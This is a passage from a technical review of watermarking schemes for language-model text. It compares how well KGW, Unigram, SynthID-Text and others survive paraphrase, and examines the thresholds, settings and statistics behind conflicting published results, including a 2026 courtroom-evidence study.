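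*Signature filtering* (Hong, Chen and Yu, 2026) compared code with prose on a larger scale. OPT-1.3B wrote 200-token continuations of 50,000 Python snippets and 50,000 C4 texts, with deliberately weak settings (δ = 0.5 and T = 0.3). The exponential scheme's true-positive rate was 31% on code and 61% on prose. KGW's rate was 10% on code and 9% on prose, but a bias this small is hardly detectable in 200 tokens at a threshold of z = 4, so the test could not have shown a difference between code and prose for KGW.

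Unigram's detector also flagged 5% of the unwatermarked code, far above the nominal rate, but almost none of the unwatermarked prose. Hong and colleagues point out that code reuses the same tokens heavily, which worsens the bias of a fixed list. Subject matter can therefore raise the false-positive rate while lowering the true-positive rate.

### Using the positions that have room

If predictable tokens add only noise, a detector could give them less weight. In the example with half the positions free, scoring only those positions would give an expected z of 4 after about 45 tokens of text instead of 83. SWEET, a method designed for code, marks and scores only high-entropy tokens. EWD leaves the watermarking step unchanged and weights each token by its entropy at detection.

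Liang and colleagues tested EWD on paper conclusions generated by Qwen2.5-14B. It raised KGW's detection rate from 48.5% to 57.3% after DIPPER at a word-change setting of 40, and from 22.2% to 45.9% after back-translation. Fernandez and colleagues tried a similar idea, ignoring low-entropy tokens in the rewritten Dickens passages, but the gain was much smaller. It was usually marginal and never exceeded 20%.

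The detector has to estimate entropy from the finished text, usually without the prompt, and the estimate can differ from the model's uncertainty when it wrote each word. Paraphrasing adds error because the detector then measures the entropy of words the base model never wrote. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Invisible Entropy* that existing entropy-based methods also tend to need the original model at detection. KGW's ordinary detector does not need the model.

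Other work changes how the watermark enters the text. Tsur, Long and colleagues (2025), in *HeavyWater and SimplexWater*, design schemes that aim to maximize detection when predictions are near-deterministic, as in code. *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs* (2026) instead uses the choice among whole outputs. A model may have several good ways to begin an answer, each of which then forces nearly all the words that follow, so the set of possible answers has some entropy even when the individual tokens have little. On the two constrained tasks in that paper, detection with token-level watermarks dropped severely as output quality rose, and schemes that choose among whole outputs did better. Such a choice can survive paraphrase only if it shows in the meaning or structure of the answer.

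### From OPT to current models

Many of the paraphrase tests described so far used OPT, a model without instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests. OPT results are a reasonable guide to mechanisms. For example, Unigram's lead over KGW after DIPPER paraphrasing, which follows from Unigram's fixed list, appeared on all three WaterPark models. But the size of the lead varied too much to predict from OPT alone, from 6 points on OPT to 30 on LLaMA-3 and 39 on Qwen.

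Detection rates measured on OPT are probably higher than most current assistants would show. After DIPPER paraphrasing, five of the six schemes, all except UPV, did worse on both newer models than on OPT. The difference can be small for some kinds of text, since the detection rate for Qwen on unparaphrased C4 was 99.2%. But a developer who knows only that a scheme kept 90% of its detections on OPT web text has little idea whether it would keep 80% or 30% on a current model's essays. For short programs, the detection rate could be close to zero even without an attack.

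None of the base models in WaterPark, the peer-review study or the post-hoc study is a reasoning model, meaning one that writes out long working before it answers. Once a model has worked out an answer in detail, its final text may be more predictable, which would weaken the watermark further. This is a guess, which an evaluator could check by measuring the entropy of the final answers.

A more useful test would use the model, temperature and tasks that a developer plans to use. *ChainMark* at least varies the model and the task. It tests three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, each from a different developer, on code, short factual answers, explanations and creative writing. It includes these tasks because they differ in entropy.

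Outsiders can't easily run such a test on a commercial model, because companies keep the keys and often the settings secret. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried to detect Claude's watermark without the key, using a published method that looks for statistical traces in answers to specially designed prompts. The test detected no watermark in ten initial configurations, although Anthropic says Claude has one. With similar sample sizes, the same test did detect the watermark in a local reference model.

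Controlled experiments found a possible reason, other than a weak watermark, why a search for one can fail. Some schemes leave a token unmarked if they have already seen its context, to avoid repeating the same bias. If the scheme counts the prompt as context already seen, it can leave the answer unmarked at the positions the test examines while marking the rest of the text. A failed search of this kind therefore doesn't show that a deployed model has no watermark, and it can't be used to estimate how much of a watermark would survive a paraphrase.

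## Why published comparisons of schemes disagree

Published comparisons sometimes rank the same watermark schemes in opposite orders. Differences in base model and subject matter explain part of this. Much of the rest comes from settings that papers treat as details, such as watermark strength, the number of tokens in the watermark's context and the detector version. Many papers omit at least one of these settings, so readers often can't tell which one caused a disagreement.

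### KGW against SynthID-Text

Liang and colleagues found KGW and SynthID-Text almost equally robust to DIPPER, while Feng and colleagues found SynthID-Text much more robust than KGW. Huo and colleagues found SynthID-Text much less robust than KGW when GPT-4.1-mini rewrote the texts. The table gives true-positive rates at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Study | Base model and text | Paraphraser | KGW | SynthID-Text |
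|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B, paper conclusions | DIPPER 20/0 | 66.7% | 65.4% |
| Liang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B, paper conclusions | DIPPER 40/0 | 48.5% | 49.8% |
| Feng and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, news, 200 tokens | DIPPER 20/0 | 56.3% | 97.8% |
| Feng and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, news, 200 tokens | DIPPER 20/20 | 49.4% | 94.8% |
| Huo and colleagues | Mistral-Small-3.1, web text | GPT-4.1-mini, plain rewrite | 77.7% | 44.1% |

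The first two studies share only one DIPPER setting, 20/0. At that setting, their KGW rates differ by 10 points and their SynthID-Text rates by 32, so they disagree mostly about SynthID-Text. The KGW rates are even closer when the models are similar. Liang and colleagues measured 53.6% for KGW at 20/0 on LLaMA-3 and web text, close to the 56.3% in the table. They did not test SynthID-Text on that model.

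Differences in context width are the most likely cause of the disagreement. Google's version of SynthID-Text hashes the previous four tokens, while KGW usually hashes one. Feng and colleagues used the previous two tokens for the schemes in their main detection tests. If they did the same in the paraphrase test, their SynthID-Text was harder to remove than Google's version, and their KGW was easier to remove than the usual one. When a paraphraser replaces 20% of tokens at random, 51% of positions keep both their token and their context at a width of two, but only 33% do at a width of four. Widening the context from two tokens to four therefore cuts SynthID-Text's expected score by about a third.

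Liang and colleagues list default settings for their other main schemes but not for SynthID-Text. If they kept Google's context width of four, the normal model with σ = 1 predicts that narrowing it to two would raise their 65.4% to about 97%, almost exactly what Feng and colleagues found. The close match is partly luck, because the base models differ and DIPPER doesn't spread its changes evenly, but context width alone could still account for the whole gap.

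KGW's strength in this test is also unknown, because Feng and colleagues do not report its bias δ. They set γ to 0.5, and KGW's detection rate on their unparaphrased 50-token texts implies that about 70% of tokens were green. That share fits δ = 1 on very varied text or δ = 2 on more predictable text. Where many next tokens are plausible, raising δ from 1 to 2 increases the expected z-score by about 65%. If they used δ = 1, KGW's detection rate after DIPPER 20/20 would have been about 93% at δ = 2, level with SynthID-Text, instead of 49%.

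Text length could also contribute, because Liang and colleagues do not state how long their Qwen texts were. They also do not state how many they tested, and the number may be small. On OPT and LLaMA-3, every KGW rate they report is a multiple of 0.2%, which is consistent with 500 texts. On Qwen, nine of KGW's 14 rates after attacks match a whole number of texts out of 18, and ten of Unigram's 14 match a whole number out of 42. KGW's 66.7% could be 12 texts out of 18, which would have a 95% confidence interval from 41% to 87%. The rates for SynthID-Text don't follow this pattern, so the tie may be between a rate from a small sample and one from a large sample.

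KGW's lead in the third study is easier to understand. Huo and colleagues ran both schemes through MarkLLM, an open-source toolkit that reimplements many watermarks. If MarkLLM keeps the original context widths, KGW should survive rewriting better, as it did. But KGW's lead came with lower text quality. On book summaries from the same Mistral model, a GPT-4.1-mini judge preferred the unwatermarked text to KGW's by 50% to 38%. It preferred SynthID-Text's output to the unwatermarked text by 54% to 39%.

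### Whether Unigram is fragile

According to Liang and colleagues, *Mark My Words*, the benchmark by Piet and colleagues, concludes that Unigram is not robust because its green list ignores context. Liang and colleagues found the opposite in their own tests, where Unigram ranked first or second on every base model after DIPPER paraphrasing at 40/0.

No pair of experiments explains this contradiction. In their review of earlier work, Liang and colleagues write that Piet and colleagues' benchmark, *Mark My Words*, compared four schemes and tested robustness only for KGW. They do not name Unigram among the four. By that account, *Mark My Words* contains no paraphrase test of Unigram to compare with their own.

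The two groups may mean different things by "robust". A fixed green list may be harder to keep secret, so Unigram could withstand ordinary paraphrase well and still be a poor choice against an attacker who works out the list. But Unigram was harder to forge when Wong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *An End-to-End Model for Logits-Based Large Language Models Watermarking*, imitated each scheme's watermark after 2,000 queries to the watermarked model. On two sets of prompts, the detector accepted 45% and 59% of the forgeries for KGW and 22% and 4% for Unigram. This experiment measured forgery, though, and removal may be easier.

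Unigram's ranking also depends on the threshold. In the Gemma-7B test by Nemecek and colleagues, Unigram beat KGW on ROC-AUC but trailed it at a false-positive rate of 1%. The evidence for Unigram's robustness to paraphrase is still fairly good because it comes from several groups, but a single table can show Unigram ahead or behind.

### Unequal watermark strength

A scheme looks more robust if it starts with a stronger watermark. The scheme by Wong and colleagues trains one small network to choose which tokens to favour and another to detect the result. Like KGW, it has a bias δ that sets the strength. The table shows its results on Llama-2-7B at four strengths, alongside KGW and Unigram at δ = 2, with DIPPER at 60/0 as the paraphraser. Perplexity is a rough measure of fluency, and lower is better. Unwatermarked text scored 6.81.

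| Scheme | Bias δ | Best F1 after DIPPER | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | 0.75 | 0.854 | 7.06 |
| Wong and colleagues | 1 | 0.898 | 7.52 |
| Wong and colleagues | 1.25 | 0.916 | 7.73 |
| Wong and colleagues | 1.5 | 0.962 | 8.57 |
| KGW | 2 | 0.858 | 8.66 |
| Unigram | 2 | 0.909 | 9.28 |

The new scheme ranks last of the three at δ = 0.75, narrowly first at 1.25 and clearly first at 1.5, so its rank depends partly on the δ chosen. Values of δ also can't be compared across schemes. The new scheme loses less fluency at δ = 1.25 than KGW does at δ = 2, yet its watermark survives paraphrase better.

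Many comparisons simply use default settings. These are some of the defaults in WaterPark, the platform that Liang and colleagues built.

| Scheme | Green share γ | Bias δ | Context width |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 0.25 | 2 | not listed |
| Unigram | 0.5 | 2 | none |
| UPV | 0.5 | 2 | 3 |
| SIR | not listed | 1 | 10 |
| Exponential scheme | none | none | 3 |

By default, KGW and Unigram both use δ = 2, but KGW uses γ = 0.25 and Unigram uses γ = 0.5. Where many tokens would fit, these settings make 71% of KGW's tokens green and 88% of Unigram's. KGW's excess over chance is larger in standard deviations, so its expected z-score is about 40% higher and it needs only half as many tokens to reach a given threshold. This favours KGW, so it can't explain why Unigram did better after DIPPER. If anything, the default settings understate Unigram's advantage.

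Watermarks with similar detection rates on unaltered text can differ in strength. In WaterPark's main test, KGW, Unigram, SynthID-Text and the exponential scheme all had detection rates above 99% on unaltered text. But with 20 tokens of OPT-1.3B text, the rate was 100% for the exponential scheme and only about 50% for Unigram. Under the normal model, that implies a score at least twice as high for the exponential scheme. The gap in detection rates disappears at 200 tokens because no rate can exceed 100%, but the stronger watermark can still lose more signal before detection fails.

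### Matching by strength or by quality

*WaterBench* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for watermark schemes, proposes a remedy. It first adjusts each scheme's settings until all the schemes have the same strength, measured by detection of unaltered text. It then compares them over nine tasks, with GPT-4 judging how well the watermarked model still follows instructions. *WaterBench* is mainly about text quality, but the same adjustment would help a paraphrase test. If two schemes start with equal detection scores, any difference after paraphrasing comes from how well each watermark survives.

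To match watermark strength in a paraphrase test, researchers need a measure that still changes as the watermark gets stronger. They can use the detection rate on texts short enough to keep it well below 100%, or the median p-value, which keeps falling.

Some researchers match text quality instead, setting each scheme as strong as a fixed limit on quality loss allows before paraphrasing. Wong and colleagues did a version of this by plotting detection against perplexity at several watermark strengths. At default settings, their scheme's F1 after DIPPER was less than 1% higher than Unigram's. At a perplexity of 8, it was 18% higher, because Unigram needs a much weaker bias to reach that perplexity. They tested each existing scheme at only three strengths, so the 18% figure depends on interpolation.

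The two methods can favour different schemes, and researchers disagree about which to use. Matching by strength isolates how well a watermark survives paraphrasing, and it needs only detector scores, which are precise and take little computation. But it ignores text quality, so a scheme is not penalised if it needs a damaging bias to reach the required strength.

Matching schemes by text quality is closer to how a developer would choose, since a company would first decide how much quality loss it can accept. This works well for schemes whose quality loss can be adjusted. It works badly for the exponential scheme, which has no δ and in principle causes no quality loss on average. In a translation test by Feng and colleagues, KGW lowered the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 21.93 to 21.36 at δ = 1 and to 19.63 at δ = 2. SynthID-Text scored 22.11. A strict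 quality limit would therefore force KGW to a bias too small to detect reliably.

Quality is also hard to measure. Huo and colleagues point out that perplexity favors repetition, because a language model can easily predict repeated sentences. They used GPT-4.1-mini as a judge, but its results conflicted. On web text from Mistral, it preferred their own scheme, SAMark, to unwatermarked text in 82% of pairs and the unwatermarked text in 5%. When it ranked the outputs of all the methods together, it placed SAMark below the unwatermarked text. The format of the question therefore mattered more than any small difference in quality.

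Liang and colleagues found that the exponential scheme and the scheme of Kuditipudi and colleagues damaged the text more than KGW did, whereas Feng and colleagues found that KGW did more damage than an exponential scheme. One possible reason is that Liang and colleagues relied largely on similarity to the unwatermarked text, while Feng and colleagues scored performance on translation and summarization. The task scores are probably the better guide to quality, because a translation can use different words and still be good.

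Nemecek and colleagues used the default settings from each scheme's original paper "to ensure fair comparison". This prevents researchers from handicapping a competitor through poor tuning, and other groups can easily repeat the test. But the inventors chose those settings for different models and purposes, so the defaults don't match the schemes on strength or text quality. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a search for better settings could show what each scheme can really do, and Qin and colleagues did such a search for *EntroBench*. A good compromise is to report results at both the default and the matched settings.

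A watermark can also be stronger because it uses more computing power. SAMark generates many candidate sentences and keeps one, so it samples about 47 tokens for every token it outputs, whereas KGW and SynthID-Text sample only one. When Huo and colleagues doubled the number of candidate sentences from 64 to 128, SAMark's detection rate after the harsher rewriting prompt rose from 88.8% to 93.8%. A fair comparison therefore reports how much computing power each scheme uses, or includes a version of each scheme that a company could afford to run.

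### Detectors and toolkits

Two studies can report different results for the same watermark because they use different detectors. Wong and colleagues tested two detectors on the same text, watermarked with their own scheme. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the neural detector caught 75% of texts after paraphrase, and a detector that counts green tokens caught 65%. In the same test, the detection rate was 50% for KGW and 61% for Unigram, so more than half of the new scheme's lead over Unigram came from its neural detector.

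Besides the average-score and Bayesian detectors described earlier, Google offers a weighted-mean detector for SynthID-Text. It gives more weight to the early rounds, which carry more evidence.

The choice of detector can matter a lot after paraphrase. Suppose the watermark's effect shrinks by a fifth from each of the 30 tournament rounds to the next. A detector with weights that fall evenly from 10 to 1 then has an expected score about 43% higher than the plain average. In the normal model, if the plain average had a true-positive rate of 24%, the weighted mean would reach 50% on the same texts at the same false-positive rate. The Bayesian detector, which learns its score from examples, may do better still on text like those examples. If a paper reports only "SynthID-Text", readers can't tell which detector it used.

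Comparisons also differ in how they implement the schemes. WaterPark followed each scheme's official documentation, while Huo and colleagues, Wong and colleagues and Nemecek and colleagues ran existing schemes through MarkLLM. A shared toolkit makes results easier to reproduce and saves researchers from implementing each scheme themselves. However, an error in the toolkit would affect all three papers, so their results don't independently confirm each other.

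Implementations of UPV, the scheme that relies on trained networks, can give very different results. Liang and colleagues detected 40% of unaltered UPV texts from Qwen, while Huo and colleagues detected at least 99% from both of their base models. After paraphrase, UPV was among the weakest token-level schemes in the first study and among the strongest in the second. Because the studies disagree even before paraphrase, the later figures are weak evidence of how well UPV survives rewriting. The difference may come from the trained networks, the base model or the threshold, and the published settings aren't enough to tell which.

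DiPmark, a scheme that shifts probability between tokens while keeping the average unchanged, also has conflicting results. Liang and colleagues measured true-positive rates of 68.5% after DIPPER 20/0 and 78.1% after 40/0, and called it robust. Heavier paraphrase shouldn't make a watermark easier to find, so the increase suggests noise or a fault in that test. Wong and colleagues measured a best F1 of 0.670 after DIPPER 60/0, barely above the 0.667 that a detector gets by flagging everything. The two tests used different measures, models and paraphrase settings, and some difference of this kind must explain why one found the scheme robust and the other found it undetectable under moderately heavy paraphrase.

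### Choices that favour the new scheme

Most paraphrase comparisons appear in papers that introduce a new scheme. Researchers know their own scheme best and have good reason to try several settings for it, but they usually run older schemes as supplied. This can make the new scheme look better even when the researchers act in good faith.

Wong and colleagues compared nine versions of their scheme on Llama-2-7B that differed in strength and components. The version they chose has exactly the same scores in that comparison as in their main results, which implies that they used the same test data for both. They did not pick the version with the highest detection rate, because its text was less fluent. Choosing a version on the test data can still create a lead by chance. If nine versions are equally good and their results vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.011, the highest-scoring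 one will on average look about 0.016 better than it is.

Huo and colleagues also explored SAMark's settings on one of the model-dataset pairs from their main results. This probably doesn't explain its lead, because SAMark also did best under the harsher prompt on a second model and a second dataset, often by 20 points or more. The simplest protection against this problem is to test on fresh data after the settings are final.

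The threshold may also be chosen using the test data, as it is for best F1, which Wong and colleagues use for most of their results. In one test after paraphrase, their scheme and Unigram tied at a best F1 of 0.92, but at a false-positive rate of 1%, their scheme had a true-positive rate of 75% and Unigram 61%. Best F1 hid a difference that would matter to a user, and in another test it could show a misleading one.

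Some tests include only texts that the detector caught before paraphrase, as Liang and colleagues did when they had ChatGPT rewrite 100 texts per scheme. Multiplying the resulting detection rate by the rate on unaltered text gives the rate over all paraphrased texts. If a detector catches 40% of UPV's unaltered texts, and 25% of those after rewriting, it catches only 10% of all paraphrased texts. For KGW, with 99% caught before rewriting, the same 25% would remain about 25%. Both schemes would score 25% on the restricted test, although their rates over all texts differ by a factor of 2.5.

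### How large a lead has to be

Language models choose words partly at random, so a repeated test gives a different result. Wong and colleagues ran their paraphrase test on Llama-2-7B five times.

| Scheme | F1 in the five trials | Mean ± standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| KGW | 0.818, 0.798, 0.844, 0.828, 0.835 | 0.824 ± 0.018 |
| Unigram | 0.910, 0.899, 0.892, 0.906, 0.882 | 0.898 ± 0.011 |
| Wong and colleagues | 0.918, 0.908, 0.909, 0.906, 0.917 | 0.912 ± 0.005 |

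In Wong and colleagues' comparison, the new scheme clearly beats KGW. It leads Unigram by 0.014, but half of that lead comes from the last trial, and the two schemes tied in the fourth. Wong and colleagues report a p-value of 0.038 and call the improvement statistically significant, but that p-value matches a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that the new scheme can't be worse. A two-sided test on the same numbers gives about 0.08, with a 95% interval for the lead from −0.003 to 0.030.

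The five trials also leave out some of the variation. All of them used the same prompts, and the paper does not describe any change of key. Elsewhere in the paper, Unigram's F1 after paraphrase on the same model is 0.909 in one table and 0.885 in another, a difference larger than the lead. KGW's figures range from 0.824 to 0.878, so it looks almost level with Unigram in one table and well behind in another.

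The usual calculation for a single test starts with the number of texts. If a detector catches a share p of n texts, the 95% interval is approximately:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 500 texts and a true-positive rate of 50%, the 95% interval runs from 45.6% to 54.4%. At a rate of 90%, it narrows to 87.4% to 92.6%. With 100 texts, a rate of 50% has an interval of about 10 points either way. Two schemes near 50%, each tested on its own 500 texts, have to differ by about 6 points before the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero. By that standard, the book-summary test by Huo and colleagues shows no clear difference between KGW (64.0%) and UPV (61.4%) after a plain rewrite, but SAMark (90.5%) is clearly better than both.

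The formula treats the threshold as exact, but error in the threshold is often larger than the error from sampling the watermarked texts. When 500 negatives set a 1% threshold, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be from 0.3% to 2.3%. In the normal model with σ = 1, a scheme with a true-positive rate of 50% at an exact 1% threshold would score from 34% to 63% over that range. The threshold can therefore move a result by about 15 points, three times as much as the sampling of the watermarked texts. Only more negatives reduce this error.

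Researchers can compare schemes more precisely with the same number of texts by using the same prompts for every scheme and comparing the results prompt by prompt. Suppose a detector catches 250 of 500 paraphrased texts under scheme A and 275 under scheme B, with 200 prompts caught under both schemes, 50 only under A and 75 only under B. If the results are treated as separate samples, B leads by 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1 to 11. The paired comparison ignores the prompts where both schemes gave the same result, and its interval runs from 0.6 to 9.4. B's lead is small but probably real, as long as the thresholds are accurate.

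### A protocol for a fair comparison

Liang and colleagues end their paper with a checklist for claims of robustness. It covers models, tasks, attacks, thresholds and text quality, but omits comparison at equal strength, detector versions and repeated runs, which a fuller protocol could include.

1. Choose the base model, sampling temperature, prompts and text length, and use them for every scheme. Set aside separate prompts for tuning and for the final test.
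2. For each scheme, record the software version, green share, bias, context width and detector. Check that it reproduces its original results on unaltered text before paraphrasing anything.
3. Tune every scheme on the tuning prompts, with the same number of attempts for old schemes and new ones. Keep two settings of each, one that matches the others in strength and one that matches them in quality.
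4. Set the threshold for each key on at least 10,000 unwatermarked texts, as long as the paraphrased texts will be. Check it on fresh negatives, including paraphrased ones.
5. Generate the test texts with at least five keys and paraphrase all of them, whether or not the detector caught them beforehand.

The test should then vary the paraphraser, the text length and the base model, one at a time. If the budget is limited, it makes more sense to drop a base model than the matched settings or the extra keys, because without those even a single-model result is hard to trust.

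Researchers disagree about how strong a paraphraser to test against. Liang and colleagues assume that the attacker's model is weak, and they recommend simple attacks such as word edits and light paraphrasing. Huo and colleagues treat a GPT-4.1-mini rewrite that avoids the original wording as the most representative test. Their choice fits current use better, since chat models that can rewrite a whole document are cheap and widely available. Simple attacks still belong in the test, because many people only edit lightly and a scheme that fails against these attacks needs no further testing.

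The report should give the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate, with an interval that accounts for uncertainty in the threshold and variation between keys. It should also give the measured false-positive rate, the length of the texts after paraphrase, the share of rewrites that kept their meaning, the loss in quality, and the computing used. Publishing every text's score would let readers apply their own thresholds. All the figures in this sample table are invented.

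| Scheme and setting | Judge prefers unwatermarked text | Unaltered, 200 tokens | DIPPER 60/0 | Chat model, new wording | Paraphrased negatives flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, default | 55% | 93% ± 2 | 50% ± 5 | 26% ± 4 | 1.1% |
| B, default | 51% | 98% ± 1 | 58% ± 5 | 30% ± 4 | 0.9% |
| A, matched on strength | 58% | 97% ± 1 | 66% ± 5 | 38% ± 5 | 1.1% |
| B, matched on strength | 50% | 97% ± 1 | 54% ± 5 | 27% ± 4 | 0.9% |
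| A, matched on quality | 52% | 84% ± 3 | 38% ± 5 | 17% ± 4 | 1.0% |
| B, matched on quality | 52% | 99% ± 1 | 60% ± 5 | 32% ± 4 | 1.0% |

In this example, scheme A's watermark survives paraphrase better, but scheme B is better for a developer who will accept only a small loss of quality. Two papers that each reported a different pair of rows could both be correct and still reach opposite conclusions.

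## Reading one result closely: the 2026 courtroom-evidence study

In July 2026, Tamim and Khan published *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, which reports that paraphrase removed 100% of the KGW and Unigram watermarks that the detectors had found, and 98.3% of those from SynthID-Text. The counts are correct, but they come from an unusual combination of 50-token texts, a very strict threshold for two of the schemes, and repeated rewrites of a handful of texts.

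### The courtroom standard and the set-up

Tamim and Khan, who have a background in digital forensics, asked whether a watermark detection could serve as evidence in a US court. They judged the schemes mainly by the Daubert test, named after a 1993 Supreme Court case. A judge applying it considers whether a method can be tested, has been peer reviewed, has a known error rate, is governed by standards and is accepted in its field.

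New laws on labelling AI output prompted the study. The EU's AI Act requires machine-readable marks on AI output, including text. This requirement has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to older ones since 2 December, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). California's SB 942 also became operative on 2 August, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). Tamim and Khan quote its requirement that disclosures be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", but in the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) that phrase applies to images, video and audio, not text.

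Tamim and Khan used MarkLLM to generate 30 texts of 50 tokens for each scheme, two from each of 15 prompts. Their models came from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 families and had 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. SynthID-Text ran on a different base model from KGW and Unigram. The model that wrote each text also paraphrased it many times. Tamim and Khan kept a paraphrase only if it stayed close to the original in meaning and changed enough of the wording.

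| | KGW | Unigram | SynthID-Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts detected before paraphrase | 9 of 30 | 5 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Valid rewrites of all 30 texts | 304 | 306 | 236 |
| Valid rewrites of the detected texts | 100 | 41 | 59 |
| Rewrites in which the watermark was lost | 100 | 41 | 58 |
| Conditional removal rate | 100% | 100% | 98.3% |
| Raw removal rate | 32.9% | 13.4% | 24.6% |

Before any editing, the detectors missed 70% of KGW texts, 83% of Unigram texts and 80% of SynthID-Text texts. With 30 texts per scheme, the 95% intervals for these rates overlap too much to rank the schemes (52% to 83% for KGW, 66% to 93% for Unigram).

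### A threshold of 4 on 50 tokens

The KGW and Unigram detectors flagged a text only if its z-score reached 4, a threshold with a nominal false-positive rate of about 0.003%. Most of the paraphrase tests described earlier allowed a rate of 1%, which is over 300 times as high.

*SLAM* (Harel-Canada and Sahai, 2026) lists MarkLLM's defaults as a green share of γ = 0.5, δ = 2 and a threshold of z = 4. At γ = 0.5, a 50-token text has 25 green tokens on average by chance, with a standard deviation of about 3.5. It needs 40 to reach z = 4, but 34 would be enough for a 1% false-positive rate.

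Most of the missed detections probably come from this choice of threshold. In the normal model with σ = 1, KGW's detection rate of 30% at z = 4 implies an average score of about 3.5. A threshold of 2.33 would detect about 87% of the same KGW texts and about 76% of the Unigram texts.

The strict threshold also makes it almost impossible to detect a watermark after paraphrase. A text with exactly 40 green tokens drops below the threshold as soon as it loses one of them. If a paraphraser replaced 30% of the tokens at random, a text that started at z = 4.2 would score about 2.1 under KGW and 3.0 under Unigram. Even a KGW text in which all 50 tokens were green, with a z of 7.1, would fall to about 3.5. The 100% removal rate was therefore close to certain before the experiment began, and the experiment could not show Unigram's usual advantage over KGW.

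Other researchers have used the same toolkit with very different results.

| Study | Text length | False-positive rate at the threshold | KGW detected before paraphrase | KGW detected after paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | 200 tokens | about 24% after paraphrase | 100% | 83.5% (GPT-3.5) |
| Harel-Canada and Sahai | up to 200 tokens | about 2.3% | 99–100% | 50–64% (DIPPER 60/0) |
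| Tamim and Khan | 50 tokens | about 0.003% | 30% | 0% (same model) |

The first row comes from *MarkLLM* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the toolkit. *MarkLLM* tested 200 watermarked and 200 unwatermarked texts and chose the threshold with the best F1. It does not give the false-positive rate after paraphrase, but its reported true-positive rate of 83.5% and F1 of 0.803 imply that the detector flagged about 49 of the 200 unwatermarked texts. The 50–64% range in the second row covers three schemes, including KGW.

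The three studies also differ in base model and paraphraser, so the table can't isolate the effect of the threshold. But read alone, the first row would suggest that KGW is robust, and the last that it is worthless. The detector in the first row wrongly flags one text in four, so a court could not use it. Harel-Canada and Sahai replaced the toolkit's default threshold with a calibrated one for every scheme, and their result is the most informative of the three.

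### One hundred rewrites of nine texts

The 100 removals for KGW come from only nine texts, each rewritten about 11 times. The 41 for Unigram come from five texts. Rewrites of the same text are not independent, because they share its names, stock phrases and starting score. If a text barely passed the threshold, almost any rewrite will bring its score below that, so ten rewrites provide little more evidence than one.

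Statisticians call such data clustered. A common approximation for the number of independent observations that clustered data are worth is:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of rewrites, m is the average number per text, and ρ measures how alike the results for one text are, from 0 for unrelated results to 1 for identical ones. With n = 100 and m = 11.1, the 100 rewrites are equivalent to fewer than 17 independent ones if ρ = 0.5, and to nine if ρ = 1.

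The 95% interval for the KGW removal rate would run from 96% to 100% if all 100 rewrites were independent, but it runs from 66% to 100% if each text counts once. For Unigram, the same change lowers the bottom of the interval from 91% to 48%. Every rewrite had the same outcome, so the data can't be used to estimate ρ. Nine texts are enough to show that removal is common at these settings, but not that it is universal.

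The headline count of 846 valid rewrites has the same weakness, because the rewrites come from 90 texts and only 15 prompts per scheme. Tamim and Khan also repeated their sessions with the same random seed, 123, which confirmed that the software gives the same output each time but added no evidence about other texts. They did find the same pattern for KGW and Unigram in a pilot with a second seed, though under a slightly different protocol.

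### Raw and conditional removal

The raw removal rate is the share of all valid rewrites for which the detector found the watermark in the original text but not in the rewrite. For KGW, that is 100 of 304. The other 204 rewrites came from texts whose watermark the detector had missed before rewriting, so they could not count as removals.

This makes the raw rate a misleading measure of robustness. Unigram and KGW both lost every watermark their detectors had found, but Unigram's raw rate is 13.4% and KGW's is 32.9% because Unigram's detector had found fewer to begin with. A detector that never found anything would score 0%, the best possible rate.

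The conditional rate leaves out texts whose watermarks were not detected before paraphrasing, so it is the right measure of how paraphrasing affects watermarks that an examiner could have used. To get the detection rate over all texts, Tamim and Khan multiply the detection rate before paraphrasing by the conditional rate, which gives 0.30 × 0 = 0 for KGW, 0.17 × 0 = 0 for Unigram and 0.20 × 0.017 ≈ 0.003 for SynthID-Text.

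The rates of 98.3% and 100% differ by one rewrite out of 59, which is no evidence that SynthID-Text is more robust. The comparison is weaker still because the base models differ, which can change both the strength of the watermark and, in this design, the skill of the paraphraser.

### SynthID-Text and the fixed threshold

For SynthID-Text, Tamim and Khan used the average-score detector, fixed the threshold at 0.5 and treated scores within 0.03 of it as uncertain. A text therefore had to score above 0.53 to count as watermarked.

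In the 2026 courtroom-evidence study, 24 of the 30 unaltered watermarked texts received an uncertain verdict, which the researchers regard as a serious defect of the scheme. Much of this comes from where they put the uncertain band. It includes 0.5, the expected score for unwatermarked text, so about 98% of unwatermarked 50-token texts would also be uncertain. Google's *SynthID* documentation describes a detector with three verdicts too, but there the developer sets two thresholds to reach chosen false-positive and false-negative rates.

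After paraphrase, the detector flagged 10 of 184 human-written control texts (5.4%, 95% interval 3.0% to 9.7%). The false-positive rate at a fixed cut-off of 0.53 depends on text length, because the average score varies more in short texts. In theory, this cut-off flags about 15% of unwatermarked texts when the detector scores 10 tokens, 1% at 50 tokens and 2 in a million at 200.

One of the flagged controls was a standard typing-test sentence, which scored 0.5656. If it was about ten words long, the detector would have scored only a few tokens, and a score that high would occur by chance about 4% of the time. Some of the excess false positives may therefore come from controls that were shorter than the watermarked texts. The bias of a single key could also contribute. Several of the 184 controls may also be rewrites of the same text, in which case the interval is too narrow.

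*MarkSec* tested the same implementation with a threshold calibrated for each run to a target false-positive rate of 1%. The thresholds ranged from 0.5099 to 0.5228, which in theory suit texts of roughly 90 to 460 scored tokens. This again shows that the threshold has to change with text length.

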